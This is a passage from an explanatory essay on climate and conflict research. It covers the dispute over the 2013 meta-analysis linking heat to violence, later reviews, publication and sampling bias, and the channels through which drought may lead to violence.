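| Previous year's weather only | −0.1% | −12.3 to 22.9 |
| Twelve extra climate measures | 7.6% | −5.2 to 20.8 |
| All three changes | 3.5% | −13.1 to 23.4 |
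| All three, but with same-year weather | 7.4% | −6.1 to 24.0 |

Most of the fall comes from the change in timing. The range includes zero in every row, even for the original sample. Buhaug and colleagues concluded that the research was inconclusive and that even their own figure of 3.5 per cent was not a meaningful estimate of any general effect.

### The reply

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, rejected all of this and accused their critics of statistical and coding errors.

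They said they had already tested for overlap in 2013, and the average had remained statistically significant even with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair of studies. A rough calculation supports this. For 21 equally precise studies, a correlation of 0.7 multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 20 × 0.7), or about 3.9. That raises it from 1.3 to about 5, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from about 1 to 21 per cent, but still excludes zero.

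They also denied assuming that every study measured the same effect, since their random-effects model allowed for differences. That's true of the random-effects model, but the 11.1 per cent and its small standard error came from precision weighting, which does assume a single effect. The random-effects model gave nearly the same average but made the Brazilian study less dominant. The published weights imply standard errors of about 2.9 points for that study and 9 for the study of African civil wars. With a τ of 7.4, the Brazilian study would count about twice as much as the African one instead of ten times as much.

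Hsiang and colleagues had the better case on timing. Buhaug and colleagues used the previous year's weather to make sure the weather came before the violence, since a war that starts in February can't be due to a heatwave the following July. But if yearly weather is close to random, including weather from after a war began should mostly add noise and push the estimate towards zero, rather than create a false effect. Using only the previous year's weather also discards the main result of several studies, such as the temperature effect that Burke's team found in the same year as the heat.

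The coding error was real but small, affecting only the critics' separate average for temperature. Their program searched for a variable called "ti" under the name "TI", so it dropped a large temperature effect from East Africa. Hsiang and colleagues also complained that two recent studies with large effects had been dropped without explanation, but the critics explained in their supplement that they had no access to the data needed to re-run those studies with the previous year's weather.

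Hsiang and colleagues then made their own estimates from the studies the critics had selected. Some of the stated p-values don't follow from the stated errors. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect is zero. The text of the reply suggests that the figure after each ± sign is a standard error, and the table is based on that assumption.

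| Version | Effect per 1σ | Stated error | Stated p | Two-sided p from the stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's weather | 3.92% | 1.69 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Previous year's weather, temperature only | 5.97% | 2.97 | below 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Both years added together | 4.14% | 1.65 | below 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Both years added together, temperature only | 11.17% | 3.71 | below 0.01 | 0.003 |
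| Same-year weather | 10.0% | 1.8 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The first three p-values are larger than stated in the reply. A one-sided test would bring the third below 0.01, but not the first two. All five results are still significant at the usual 0.05 level.

However, the defence that worked for the 2013 average doesn't work for the first three, because even a little overlap between studies would make them statistically insignificant. The critics' selection contains 16 estimates, several of them from the same papers. If all 16 were equally precise, an average correlation of only 0.05 between them would raise all three p-values above 0.05.

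Hsiang and colleagues obtained the 10.0 per cent figure by replicating a chart from the critics' supplement. In the published supplement, that chart covers only civil conflict and omits the 12 extra climate measures. When the critics included those measures and used same-year weather, their estimate was 7.4 per cent.

In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Vestby (2014) conceded "a minor coding error" and agreed that the original comment could have explained some of its changes more clearly. They thought the other charges were largely misdirected and that their concerns about the 2013 meta-analysis remained valid.

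The two sides' estimates of the effect were closer than their language suggests. With the previous year's weather, the critics estimated 3.5 per cent and Hsiang and colleagues estimated 3.92 per cent. They disagreed much more about the range around the estimate.

### The average and the next case

Hsiang and colleagues accused their critics of confusing the spread of the data with uncertainty about the average. They gave the example of 100 people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The average age is 50.5, with a confidence interval of about 45 to 56. It would be wrong to say the average might be 4 or 96 just because some people are that young or old.

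The same distinction applies to the 2013 figures for intergroup conflict. The average is 11.1, its standard error is 1.3 and the standard deviation between studies is 7.4.

$$\text{Average effect: } 11.1 \pm 1.96 \times 1.3 \approx 8.6 \text{ to } 13.6$$

$$\text{Effect in a new setting: } 11.1 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{7.4^2 + 1.3^2} \approx -4 \text{ to } 26$$

The second range is close to the −2.7 to 27.3 that Buhaug and colleagues reported for the original sample. They defended a range much like a prediction interval, while Hsiang and colleagues defended a confidence interval.

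Buhaug and colleagues were wrong to conclude from their prediction interval that the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The interval could include zero even if the average were well above it and all but a few countries had a positive effect. Hsiang and colleagues were also wrong to dismiss the interval as useless for inference, because anyone who wants to predict what a hot year will do in a country outside the sample needs it. It gives a chance of about 7 per cent that heat or abnormal rainfall goes with *less* conflict there. In 2013, Hsiang and colleagues put that chance at 10 per cent.

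The narrower range also understates the uncertainty, because its standard error of 1.3 leaves out the variation in true effects between studies. If those effects have a standard deviation of 7.4, even 21 perfectly measured studies would give an average with a standard error of 7.4/√21, or 1.6. In their next review, *Climate and Conflict* (2015), Burke, Hsiang and Miguel used a random-effects approach throughout, with 55 studies. They estimated that each 1σ rise in temperature increased intergroup conflict by 11.3 per cent and interpersonal violence by 2.4 per cent. The error on the intergroup estimate was about 3 points, compared with 2 on the temperature estimate in 2013.

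A pooled average can hide large, real differences between settings, even within one continent. Eberle, Rohner and Thoenig (2023) studied violence in Africa from 1997 to 2014 and found that one extra degree raised the probability of conflict by 54 per cent in areas where farmers and herders live side by side, and by 17 per cent elsewhere.

*Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (2025) uses an average across many places to make a claim about one country. It takes the 2015 review's pooled effect of low rainfall, 3.54 per cent per 1σ with an error of 1.2, and applies it to the drought that preceded the Syrian civil war. It estimates that human-caused climate change increased Syria's conflict risk by 1.1 to 7.3 per cent, and rejects the possibility of no effect with p below 0.01. But the error of 1.2 applies to the average, and Syria's own response to drought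 could be much larger than that average, or zero. The paper does caution that it would be unwarranted to blame the whole war on climate change.

### The 2024 update

The next review, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), came after the research had roughly doubled in size. It again found that extreme climate goes with more violence. Its average estimates were still highly statistically significant, but smaller than before.

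In *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel summarise the new meta-analysis, which covers 80 studies, for a wider audience. They expect the average change in climate by 2050 to raise group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent and interpersonal violence by 3.8 to 7.6 per cent. Eight studies of self-harm imply an increase of 4.3 to 8.6 per cent.

In each range the upper figure is exactly twice the lower one. This fits the 2013 projection that most places would warm by 2σ to 4σ by 2050. If the new projection uses the same warming, the effects per 1σ are:

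| Outcome | 2013, temperature | 2024, implied | 2013 effect with 2–4σ of warming | 2024 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group conflict | 13.2% | 2.45% | 26 to 53% | 4.9 to 9.8% |
| Interpersonal violence | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.6 to 9.2% | 3.8 to 7.6% |

Burke and colleagues describe the new estimates as "somewhat smaller" than the old ones. That's fair for interpersonal violence, but the implied effect for group conflict has fallen by about four-fifths. In 2013 group conflict seemed nearly six times as sensitive to heat as interpersonal violence, and now the two seem almost equally sensitive.

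The implied 2.45 per cent is also smaller than the 3.5 per cent that Buhaug and colleagues proposed ten years earlier, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the critics included only civil conflict and used the previous year's weather. Even so, the newer evidence supports their view that the 2013 average was too high, but not their view that there was no detectable average effect.

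An effect of 2.45 per cent per 1σ would not count as important by the 2013 standard of 10 per cent. However, Hsiang and colleagues argued at the time that even 3 per cent might matter, because ordinary weather varies over a range of about 4σ, so the risk of conflict would vary by 12 per cent between the coolest and hottest years. At 2.45 per cent per 1σ, the risk would vary by just under 10 per cent. That could mean a lot of additional violence where violence is common, but any one country's risk of civil war would change little.

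### Why the scale of the data matters

The 2024 review also illustrates how the estimates can change with the spatial and temporal scale of the data. A study of a continent might use data for each country and year, or for each small square of land and month.

The size of a 1σ effect depends partly on the size of σ. Averaging over a whole country and year smooths out local heatwaves, so σ might be 0.4 °C for a country's yearly average and 1.5 °C for one district's monthly average. If each extra degree raises conflict by 10 per cent in both cases, the 1σ effect is 4 per cent in the country study and 15 per cent in the district study, even though people in both respond identically to heat.

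Heat can also shift violence from one place to another. Suppose heat in one district draws in fighters from the next, so that the first has five more attacks and the second has four fewer. A study of the hot district alone will find five extra attacks, but a study of the whole country will find one. Heat can also shift violence in time, by bringing forward an attack that would have happened a month later. This is why Hsiang and colleagues added the effects of two years together in their 2014 reply.

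Studies that use large units also miss some violence. If a country already has a civil war, a yes-or-no measure for the whole country stays at "yes" when fighting spreads to another province, but separate measures for small squares on a map can show the spread.

*The impacts of climate variability on conflict risk in conflict-prone regions worldwide* removes some of these differences by using half-degree grid squares and yearly data throughout, from 2000 to 2019. It finds that 1σ of extra heat raises the incidence of conflict by 0.81 per cent, a decrease in rainfall raises it by 1.04 per cent and an increase in extreme rainfall raises it by 2.53 per cent. All three effects are far below the 2013 average, and they vary between countries. The study attributes much of the earlier disagreement to differences in scale and in the definition of conflict. It also covers a later period than most of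 the African studies, so the smaller effects could partly reflect a change over time.

### El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and changes temperature and rainfall across much of the tropics. Researchers can use it to study climate on a larger scale than local weather. In *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate*, Hsiang, Meng and Cane (2011) compared El Niño with outbreaks of civil conflict around the world from 1950 to 2004. Hsiang and colleagues later described El Niño's effect on conflict within the same year as large and significant.

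El Niño affects the whole world at once, so including a separate constant for each year would remove it from the model. The study has only 55 years to compare, however many countries it includes, and it depends more than a local study does on the assumption that no other worldwide change coincided with El Niño.

*Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) finds an effect of the opposite sign for a different outcome, the number of violent incidents on cropland in the first months after the harvest. It counts these incidents in small grid squares and separates attacks on civilians (one-sided violence) from fighting between armed groups (two-sided violence). It measures El Niño by the Pacific's temperature in December.

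When the study leaves out the 1 per cent of squares with the most conflict, each extra degree of warmth in the Pacific is associated with 3.7 per cent less one-sided violence on cropland that El Niño affects. Two-sided violence is 2.1 per cent lower, but that decrease isn't statistically significant. When the study leaves out conflict-prone countries instead, one-sided violence is 5.1 per cent lower and two-sided violence is 3.2 per cent lower, and both decreases are clearly significant.

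The two studies can both be right, because one counts outbreaks of civil war and the other counts raids after the harvest. The same El Niño could make a new civil war more likely somewhere in the tropics and also reduce raids by shrinking the harvest and leaving farmers with less for raiders to steal. But the newer result weakens the 2013 argument, which relied on every modern estimate linking warmer conditions, including El Niño, to more conflict.

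### From a hot year to a hotter climate

All the projections for 2050 multiply the effect of a short shock by the size of a lasting change. Hsiang and colleagues stated the assumption behind this, which is that future populations would respond as present ones do. There are reasons to think this method could make the projections either too high or too low.

Farmers can't switch crops or build irrigation during a single hot summer, but they can over thirty years. If they do, a lasting change in climate would have a smaller effect than a short one. But a family may get through one bad harvest by selling its animals and have nothing left to sell after the third. In that case, the lasting change would have the larger effect.

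The effect of permanent warming also depends on whether people respond to heat itself or to heat they aren't used to. Suppose a region warms permanently by 2σ. If heat itself causes violence, conflict stays about 5 per cent higher on the 2024 figures. If people respond to departures from what they expect, conflict rises at first and then returns to normal. Past data can hardly distinguish between these possibilities, because temperatures mostly varied around a stable average, so a hot year was also an unusual one. This problem resembles Ciccone's objection to the rainfall studies, which had treated a return to normal as if it were a drought.

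It is also unclear whether the effect stays proportional for larger changes. Only about one year in twenty falls more than 2σ from normal, so a permanent rise of 4σ is beyond nearly all the data. At the 2013 estimate of 13.2 per cent per 1σ, the increase for a 4σ rise is 53 per cent if the effect is added four times, or 64 per cent if it is compounded.

Hsiang and colleagues anticipated the argument from adaptation. They pointed out that many of the links between heat and intergroup conflict came from Africa and the tropics, where people should already be used to heat. They also cited evidence of violence after climate changes that lasted decades or centuries.

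Neither point is conclusive. Hot countries tend to be poorer, which could make them more vulnerable and so hide any adaptation. The evidence on slow changes comes largely from farming societies before the twentieth century, and much of it concerns drought or *cooling*. Hsiang and colleagues acknowledged that no study had measured how much adaptation could reduce the effect of climate on conflict. The 2024 projections leave out future adaptation, such as new safety nets.

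In 2013 they argued that adaptation would have to be "dramatic" to offset the expected rise in conflict. That was a reasonable inference from an effect of 13 per cent per 1σ. With an effect of about 2.5 per cent, much smaller adaptations could offset the rise. The effect of temperature on conflict in Africa faded after 2002, which may be an example of this.

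## How far has selection shaped the published findings?

One possible reason why the pooled effect of heat on group conflict fell so far between 2013 and 2024 is that the early average was too high, because the results available for pooling were not a fair sample of the results researchers had obtained. This could happen in three ways:

- **Publication bias:** researchers write up striking results, and journals accept them, more often than dull ones.
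- **Selective reporting:** a researcher runs several versions of an analysis and reports the most striking.
- **Sampling bias:** researchers study some places much more than others, for reasons connected with the violence there.

Publication bias and selective reporting overlap. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) treats selective reporting as one source of publication bias. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2015) prefer to call the whole problem "selective reporting", because the problem can affect unpublished studies too. But the remedies differ, because a reviewer who tracks down every unpublished paper will reduce publication bias but may still be collecting selectively reported results.

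### What a filter does to an average

Suppose the true effect is 2.5 per cent, the figure the IGC gives for the 2024 estimate, and every study has a standard error of 5 points. If journals publish only positive, statistically significant results, a study needs an estimate above 9.8 per cent (1.96 × 5) to be published.

$$\text{share published} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{9.8 - 2.5}{5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.46) \approx 0.07$$

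$$\text{average published estimate} = 2.5 + 5 \times \frac{\varphi(1.46)}{1 - \Phi(1.46)} \approx 12$$

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and φ is the height of the curve there. Journals publish about 7 per cent of the studies, and those studies report an average effect of 12 per cent, nearly five times the true effect. This can happen without anyone cheating. If the true effect were zero, the published average would still be 11.7 per cent.

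The standard error of 5 and the filter are both invented, so this example shows what selection can do, not what happened in research on climate and conflict. The real filter can't have been this strict, because the 2013 sample included studies with no significant effect. If journals instead published every significant positive result and one in five of the others, the published average in this example would be 4.6 per cent.

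### How to look for a filter

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Without selection, the precise studies cluster near the true effect and the imprecise ones spread evenly to both sides, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If only significant positive results are published, most of the points at the lower left are missing, and the imprecise studies that remain are those that happened to get large estimates.

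The next table applies the strict filter to studies of different precision, all with a true effect of 2.5 per cent. The *t*-statistic, a measure of statistical strength, is the estimate divided by its standard error.

| Standard error | Share published | Average published estimate | Average *t*, all studies | Average *t*, published studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 3.0% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 24% | 5.1% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
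| 5 | 7% | 12.0% | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4% | 23.7% | 0.25 | 2.4 |

Economists test for a lopsided funnel by fitting a line through the published estimates:

$$b_j = \beta + \delta s_j + \text{error}$$

As before, *b* is a study's estimate and *s* its standard error. If δ is clearly above zero, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests selection. β is the line's value at *s* = 0, an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find. Fitting the line to the four averages in the table, weighted by precision, gives a δ of about 2.3 and a β of about 0.7. The test would therefore detect the filter but overcorrect for it, because β is well below the true effect of 2.5.

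A related test compares *t*-statistics with sample sizes. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a study with a hundred times as many observations should have a *t*-statistic about ten times as large. Without a filter, *t* rises from 0.25 in the bottom row to 2.5 in the top row. Among published studies it rises only from 2.4 to 3.0, because small studies get published only if their estimates are inflated. A *t*-statistic that hardly grows with sample size is a warning sign of such a filter. Hsiang and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2013.

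Both tests can mislead if the small studies and the large ones measure different things. In the 2013 data, the precision-weighted averages were below the medians for both intergroup conflict and interpersonal violence, which is what selection would produce. But this is weak evidence of selection, because the most precise study of intergroup conflict was about Brazilian land invasions, which may respond less to weather than civil wars do.

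The tests can also miss real selection. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) gives an example from another field. The studies with the strongest research designs showed no sign of a lopsided funnel, but there were only eight of them, with 81 estimates, and the paper concludes that the test could neither detect nor rule out selection in that group. The 2013 average for intergroup conflict used 21 estimates, many from overlapping African data, so a test that found no sign of selection there would also be weak evidence that there was none.

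The electricity paper also used a caliper test, which counts the results just above and just below the threshold for significance. If researchers adjust their models until they reach significance, too many results should be just above the threshold. In the electricity research, 51 per cent of the weaker studies' results near the threshold were above it, about what chance would give. Those studies nevertheless had a lopsided funnel, which the paper attributes to researchers selecting estimates for their size and sign rather than their significance.

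### Choosing among results

Selective reporting can inflate published estimates even when every study is published. Suppose that the true effect is again 2.5 per cent with a standard error of 5, and that each researcher tries five versions of the analysis with unrelated errors and reports the largest estimate. The average reported estimate will be 8.3 per cent. Real versions share most of their data, so their errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.7, the average reported estimate will be 5.7 per cent, still more than double the true effect.

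The African disputes showed how many versions of an analysis can be defended. A researcher may recheck the data only after a disappointing result, without noticing the pattern.

Buhaug and colleagues' 2014 comment contains some evidence on selection. The 12 climate measures it added from studies already in the sample all had smaller effects than the 2013 average. Hsiang and colleagues called this criticism odd, arguing that a meta-analysis is supposed to summarise the main results of its studies. They accused their critics of concentrating on results that the original researchers had never claimed were important.

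That is a reasonable defence if researchers choose their main result before they see the numbers. A study of heat may include rainfall only as a control, so the two are not equal tests of the theory. But if researchers choose a main result because it is large, an average of main results will be too high. The 12 measures are consistent with both explanations.

Registering a study's design before seeing any results would help. Havranek and colleagues note that many of the best medical journals require this for clinical trials, and that the American Economic Association agreed to set up a registry for randomised experiments. This is harder for studies of weather and war, because the records are public and a researcher could look at them before registering a plan.

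### The 2013 defence

Hsiang and colleagues gave six reasons for thinking that publication bias was not driving their findings. Some are much better than others.

1. *They included working papers, which removed selection by editors.* It removes some. But somebody still decided to write up each working paper and chose which results went into it.
2. *The findings recur in several disciplines and many samples.* This makes a single fluke unlikely. It doesn't help if all the disciplines prefer positive results.
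3. *After so many positive findings since 2009, a researcher might gain more by publishing a different one.* This is plausible, and the exchanges over Africa show that journals did print dissent. It is a guess about incentives, though, and later evidence points the other way.
4. *Many studies used climate only as a tool for answering another question, so their authors had little stake in the climate result.* This is a good argument where weather is a minor control, as in a study of American football and family violence that they cite. It is a poor one for some of their other examples, which include Miguel and colleagues' 2004 paper. Its conclusion about economic shocks would have been hard to sustain if rainfall had been unrelated to conflict.
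5. *They re-analysed the raw data from many studies in a common model, which may have undone choices that flattered the results.* This is the best of the six, because it deals directly with selective reporting. Some results that were significant in the original studies became marginal or insignificant. It also suggests that some of the original choices did flatter the results. The common model still left open which climate variable and which conflict data to use.
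6. *Their test of statistical strength against sample size found no systematic evidence of strong bias*, either in absolute terms or compared with other social sciences.

The comparison in the sixth reason is less reassuring than it sounds, because research on climate and conflict could be typical of the social sciences and still have a serious problem with selection. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) surveyed more than 68,000 meta-analyses in four fields and found the most severe bias in economics. Correcting for selection lowered the median probability that an effect existed from 99.9 to 29.7 per cent in economics, from 99.8 to 70.7 per cent in environmental sciences, and from 98.9 to 55.7 per cent in psychology.

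These are medians across thousands of topics, so they can't show that the climate effect is illusory. But they mean a reader should initially expect some inflation and want more than a clean result from one weak test.

### The missing-studies calculation

In 2014 Hsiang and colleagues took another approach to the complaint that their sample left out weak results, asking how many missing studies it would take to overturn their average. For the missing studies they used copies of a 2011 paper by Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, which tested whether drought causes civil war in Africa. Its estimate was the most unfavourable to their conclusion in the sample.

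| Copies added to the original 21 estimates | Average effect per 1σ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% ± 1.3 |
| 5 | 10.4% ± 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.2% ± 1.3 |
| More than 80 | No longer distinguishable from zero |

They argued that they could be that wrong only if they had omitted about four out of every five existing studies. This is a convincing answer to the charge that they had picked the wrong studies from the published literature, because their critics could not point to 80 omitted studies.

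It is less convincing as evidence about the size of the effect. Each copy lowers the average by only about 0.15 points, apparently because the 2011 estimate is imprecise and gets little weight. Five studies that found no effect, each as precise as the one on Brazilian land invasions, would halve the average to 5.5 per cent. Twenty would cut it to 2.2 per cent, though it would still be statistically significant. However, studies that precise are the least likely to go unpublished.

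A more serious problem is that the calculation takes the 21 original estimates at face value. In the worked example with the strict filter, researchers would have run about 290 studies to produce 21 published ones. The true effect would be 2.5 per cent, but the published studies would average 12 per cent. It would take more than 600 additional studies with estimates of exactly zero to make that average insignificant, although finding the 270 or so missing studies would be enough to reveal the true effect. A reviewer could correctly conclude from the calculation that an effect exists, but not that it is as large as 12 per cent.

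Selective reporting puts even the existence of an effect in doubt. If the true effect were zero and 21 researchers each reported the largest of five unrelated estimates, their average would be 5.8 per cent and would look highly significant. Counting missing studies couldn't expose the error, because none would be missing. Only re-analysing the raw data, the fifth of the 2013 reasons, offers any protection against this.

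### Later tests

Neither the abstract of *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* nor the column by Burke and colleagues that summarises it reports a test for publication bias. The average estimate could have fallen because the early estimates were inflated or because the newer studies measured weather and violence in smaller units. The pooled figures alone can't separate these causes.

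The best independent evidence comes from research on a related question, whether changes in local income affect conflict in low- and middle-income countries. In *Internal conflicts and shocks*, Laville and Mandon (2025) collected 2,464 estimates from 64 studies of areas within countries and found several publication biases related to researchers' choices of method. According to the 2023 working-paper version, studies are less likely to be published when they don't find the effects researchers expected from theory.

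After Laville and Mandon corrected for this selection, the effects of good and bad years were no longer symmetric. Shocks that raised farm income were associated with less conflict on average, but shocks that lowered it had no average effect. The standard linear model assumes that a bad harvest raises the risk of conflict about as much as a good one lowers it, and most of the argument about drought concerns bad harvests. Yet they report that nearly 70 per cent of the studies looked at the harmful effects of income shocks, and that journals favoured studies in which a fall in income raised the risk of conflict.

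This finding counts against the third of the 2013 reasons, that a surprising result would be easier to publish. It doesn't refute the climate findings as a whole. The studies cover commodity prices as well as weather, and heat might affect violence without affecting farm income, for example by making people more aggressive. But farm income is one of the most popular explanations for why drought would lead to war, and correcting for selection removed the average effect of bad farming years.

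Laville and Mandon also found that the region studied, the choice of controls and the way researchers measured shocks explained a substantial part of the differences between estimates. Mandon warned against using the results to recommend policy to countries outside the study areas. How well such results apply elsewhere depends partly on which countries researchers have chosen to study.

### Which places researchers study

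Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic journals, for work on climate and conflict from 1990 to 2017. They counted how often the publications mentioned each country and continent. Africa had 77 mentions and Asia 45, although Asia has far more people and many fragile, climate-exposed places. South America and Oceania hardly appeared. Kenya and Sudan were mentioned most, 11 times each, followed by Egypt with eight and India, Nigeria and Syria with seven.

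They then used a Poisson regression, a model suited to counts, to see what predicted the number of mentions. Three results stand out:

- Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths between 1989 and 2015 had almost three times as many mentions as other countries, with other factors held constant. Six of the ten most-mentioned countries were also among the ten with the most battle deaths.
- Exposure and vulnerability to climate change did not predict more mentions. On one index of climate risk, the countries at greater risk had *fewer*.
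- Former British colonies had more mentions. Adams and colleagues suggested that these countries have better data, such as long weather records.

They call the last pattern a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The availability of conflict data may have influenced research in the same way on a larger scale. Until recently, the large datasets that locate each violent event covered only Africa. Of the 35 statistical studies in the sample, 65 per cent dealt with Africa.

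The results held when Adams and colleagues dropped Kenya and Sudan, and when they looked only at African countries. The ten most studied countries included none of the ten most exposed to climate change and none of the ten most at risk. Eleven of those 20 exposed or at-risk countries did not appear at all, including Haiti, Honduras, Yemen and the Philippines. Homer-Dixon's team had studied the Philippines in the 1990s, so the count evidently missed some relevant work, perhaps because that project was about environmental scarcity in general. Scopus also covers mainly English-language journals, which probably exaggerates how much more often former British colonies are studied.

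*Does Climate Change Cause More War?* (2018), a news article from the week Adams and colleagues' paper came out, reported that other researchers had doubts about the paper's value. Some doubt is justified. Many researchers think climate makes existing tensions worse, and if they are right, it makes sense to study places that have them. Adams and colleagues accept this and say they do not mean to criticise individual studies. Their regressions also explain how often researchers mention a country, not how large an effect they find there. The paper claims that biased sampling makes the link between climate and conflict seem stronger than it is. That is a plausible inference from the pattern, but the regressions did not measure it.

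The criticism also applies differently to different kinds of research. A large-N study of Africa includes many peaceful countries and years, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. With fixed effects, such a study compares each country only with itself, so the choice of countries doesn't bias the estimate for those in the sample, but the estimate may not hold for other countries.

Suppose that a drought raises the risk of civil conflict from 20 to 24 per cent in three fragile countries, and that seven stable countries have no risk with or without a drought. The average increase is four percentage points in a study of the fragile countries and 1.2 points in a study of all ten. The *percentage* increase is 20 per cent in both studies, because including the stable countries lowers the average risk and the average effect in the same proportion. A 1σ effect expressed as a percentage can therefore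 be the same in both samples even when the number of extra conflicts per country is very different.

### Droughts without wars

Sampling bias does more damage in case studies that, like Homer-Dixon's, start from the violence. Suppose that researchers had complete records of 300 periods in various countries, of which 200 were droughts:

| | War followed | No war followed | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
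| Drought | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| No drought | 5 | 95 | 5% |

Drought makes no difference to the risk of war here. But a researcher who studies only the 15 wars will find that a drought came before ten of them, and may be able to tell a convincing story about each. The researcher never looks at the 190 droughts that passed without a war, which would correct the impression that drought makes war more likely.

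Syria, the best-known real case, had a drought for several years before its civil war began in 2011, and researchers have studied the connection intensively. The same drought affected Jordan and Lebanon, where no large-scale violence broke out. Adams and colleagues point out that there has been little analysis of how those two countries responded.

The comparison shows that the drought alone was not enough to cause a civil war, though it may still have contributed to the one in Syria. The three countries differed in their governments, their economies and how severe their existing grievances were, and drought might be dangerous only in combination with some of these. *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) supports a similar view. But three countries are too few to show which difference mattered.

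Studying Jordan and Lebanon could still be more useful than studying Syria again, because it might show how people and governments kept the drought from leading to war. Researchers would find more such cases if they chose countries by the severity of the drought before checking whether fighting followed.

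## How does a weather shock lead to violence, and what stops it?

Syria, Jordan and Lebanon went through the same drought, and only Syria had a civil war. To explain the difference, researchers need to know what steps lead from drought to violence. They call each possible sequence of steps a channel. Several channels can operate at once, and a policy that blocks one may not affect another.

### Lost farm income

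> poor rain → poor harvest → lower wages → fighting pays relatively well

This argument is about opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. A farm labourer who joins a rebel group gives up a season's wages. If the crop fails, those wages fall, and the same offer from the rebels becomes more attractive.

Some of the best evidence that rain affects violence through crops comes from its timing. Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2021), in *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which bad weather led to conflict only if it came during the growing season. They also cite a study of the Philippines, where extra rain helps the crop in the dry season and harms it in the wet season. Extra dry-season rain was associated with less conflict, and extra wet-season rain with more. If rain affected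 violence only by blocking roads or keeping people indoors, its effect should have the same direction in both seasons. Koubi describes a similar reversal at sea. Warmer water reduced fish production off East Africa, where piracy increased, and raised it in the South China Sea, where piracy decreased.

But a good harvest also gives armed groups more to steal. Gatti and colleagues cite research in which higher yields drove conflict in Africa, and Laville and Mandon found no average effect of bad farming years on conflict in their corrected estimates. Poverty may make fighters cheaper to recruit while good harvests make raiding more profitable. If so, a study that averages over both effects will find very little.

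### A weaker state

> poor harvest → less tax revenue → weaker police, army and public services → rebels see an opening

A drought also increases what people need from the government just as the government has less to spend, and unfair relief can anger those who miss out. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019), a panel of 11 specialists rated the evidence on this channel as limited and the agreement among researchers as low to medium. They noted that state weakness has persistent features that are difficult to change, which suggests that a single bad harvest alters it only slightly.

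### Unequal losses, food prices and water

> uneven losses → one group falls behind another → resentment → violence

Burke and colleagues describe a study by Guariso and Rogall of rainfall across ethnic homelands in Africa. Conflict was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group got less rain than a more advantaged neighbour. A country's average rainfall could be normal in such a year, so a study using national averages would miss the shock.

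A poor harvest can also raise food prices, and Gatti and colleagues cite evidence that social unrest increases when food becomes more expensive. High prices help farmers who still have grain to sell but hurt families in the city, so the unrest might happen far from the fields.

People may also compete for the water itself. *Water scarcity and rioting* (2018) divided sub-Saharan Africa into half-degree squares and used monthly data. A drop of one standard deviation in a drought index, meaning drier conditions, raised the likelihood of a riot in a given square and month by 8.3 per cent. The monthly timing fits competition for water better than lost harvests, which take longer to reduce incomes.

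But resentment doesn't always lead to violence. Mach and colleagues' panel pointed out that a group that has lost a lot may also be less able to organise a rebellion.

### Migration

> drought or flood → people move → tension with the people already there → violence at the destination

*A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 statistical studies and found no general effect of climate-related migration on conflict. People who moved to adapt to the climate could raise the risk of armed conflict and unrest where they arrived, but only under certain environmental, social or political conditions. Their departure could also reduce armed conflict in the places they left by relieving pressure there.

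A study that looks only at destinations would therefore miss the benefit while counting the harm. All the review's evidence on people displaced by disasters has this problem. That evidence suggests that floods and storms can raise the incidence of armed conflict at the destination rather than its onset, so displacement may add to fighting already under way.

In *Effects of Weather-Induced Migration on Sons of the Soil Riots in India*, Bhavnani and Lacina (2015) found that migration within India led to riots. They expected the effect to be worse where migrants and locals competed economically, but found no sign of this. That counts against the usual explanation, competition for jobs, but not against the link between migration and riots.

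### Heat and aggression

> hot day → discomfort and irritability → aggression

Heat could also lead to violence without damaging a harvest, so this channel could operate in a rich city. Koubi reports a study of 38,870 baseball games in which pitchers hit batters more often on uncomfortably hot days. Burke and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers varied the temperature of laboratories in Nairobi and Berkeley while people played games for money. In the heat, Nairobi participants from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups were more willing to destroy other players' winnings. Because the researchers controlled the temperature, this is good evidence that heat caused the change. It also suggests that politics affects how people respond to heat, even though the response sounds purely physical.

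Koubi contrasts this with a study of 15 large American cities over 14 years, in which 94 per cent of the correlations between temperature and crime were statistically insignificant. Chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant, so the study doesn't support the heat channel. But it may also be only weak evidence against it. If each correlation used one observation a year, it would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a moderate effect.

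Heat seems to explain assaults better than it explains civil war. A rebellion needs money, weapons and months of organisation, and the irritability that heat causes is unlikely to last that long.

### Why the channel is hard to prove

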